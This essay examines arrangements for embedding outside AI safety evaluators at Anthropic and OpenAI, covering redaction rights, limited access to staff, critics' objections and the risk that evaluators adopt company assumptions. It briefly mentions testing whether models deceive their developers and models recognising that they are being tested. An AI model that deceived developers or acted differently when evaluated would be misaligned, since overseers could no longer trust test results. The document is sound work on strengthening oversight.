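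Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

If a company can redact an outside evaluation, readers may not see the evidence behind its conclusions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but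 can't check METR's reasoning.

OpenAI can also request redactions, and its terms bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the board could learn of a fault in an unreleased model without the public finding out. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

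OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use. To prevent it from hiding a blind spot, the assessors could seal a dated list of findings before the company starts repairs.

### The case for embedding and the replies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It gives three general reasons. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, as much as on the model. And a model may recognise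 that it is being tested, so outsiders may need deeper access to interpret its behaviour.

The argument about timing is strong, because nobody can find a fault in a version they never saw. But it supports early access, much of which a company could provide without having outsiders work in its offices. It also doesn't show that assessors present before the incident would have looked for the right fault. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it does this kind of work, but it is frank about the risks. Its later *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

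Several critics think OpenAI's programme already falls short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She says these conversations help outsiders find their own blind spots. She also objects that none of the four can read the company's internal messages.

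If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. An employee who has noticed a failure but fears a manager's reaction may therefore not mention it. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In September, Apollo had called for access equivalent to an employee's. Its November announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes a more limited arrangement as a step in that direction.

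More access wouldn't satisfy every critic. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, without the legal powers a bank supervisor has.

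### Whether embedded outsiders come to think like employees

Some outsiders may already share a company's assumptions. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

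Social ties don't prove that METR's judgements are biased, and its published reviews show that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developer didn't intend. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

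These disagreements are about how well Anthropic supported its answers, but an assumption both organisations share is more likely to affect which questions they ask. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. A team studying those subjects has little reason to check whether a chatbot gives bad advice to a grieving user or repeats an ethnic stereotype. All four organisations could therefore work with complete integrity and still miss OpenAI's cultural blind spots.

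In September, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that addresses this problem. It asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and to encourage them to report where they disagree with each other and with employees. It also says evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company or accept payment that depends on their findings. A company could meet all these conditions and still choose evaluators from the same social circle, so it should let people outside that circle propose some of the evaluators.

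No published study measures whether embedded assessors gradually adopt a company's views, but the assessors could check this themselves. Before their first day, they could write and seal a list of the failures they intend to look for. Every month, they could compare their new tests with those of the company's staff and those of colleagues who stayed outside the company. If they were absorbing the company's assumptions, their tests would increasingly resemble the staff's, and they would look for fewer and fewer of the failures on their list.

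Some of that change would be healthy, since an assessor who learns that a fault can't occur should stop looking for it. So assessors should record why they drop each concern. A test result or a detail of the software is a good reason, but "Nobody here worries about that" suggests they have started to think like employees.
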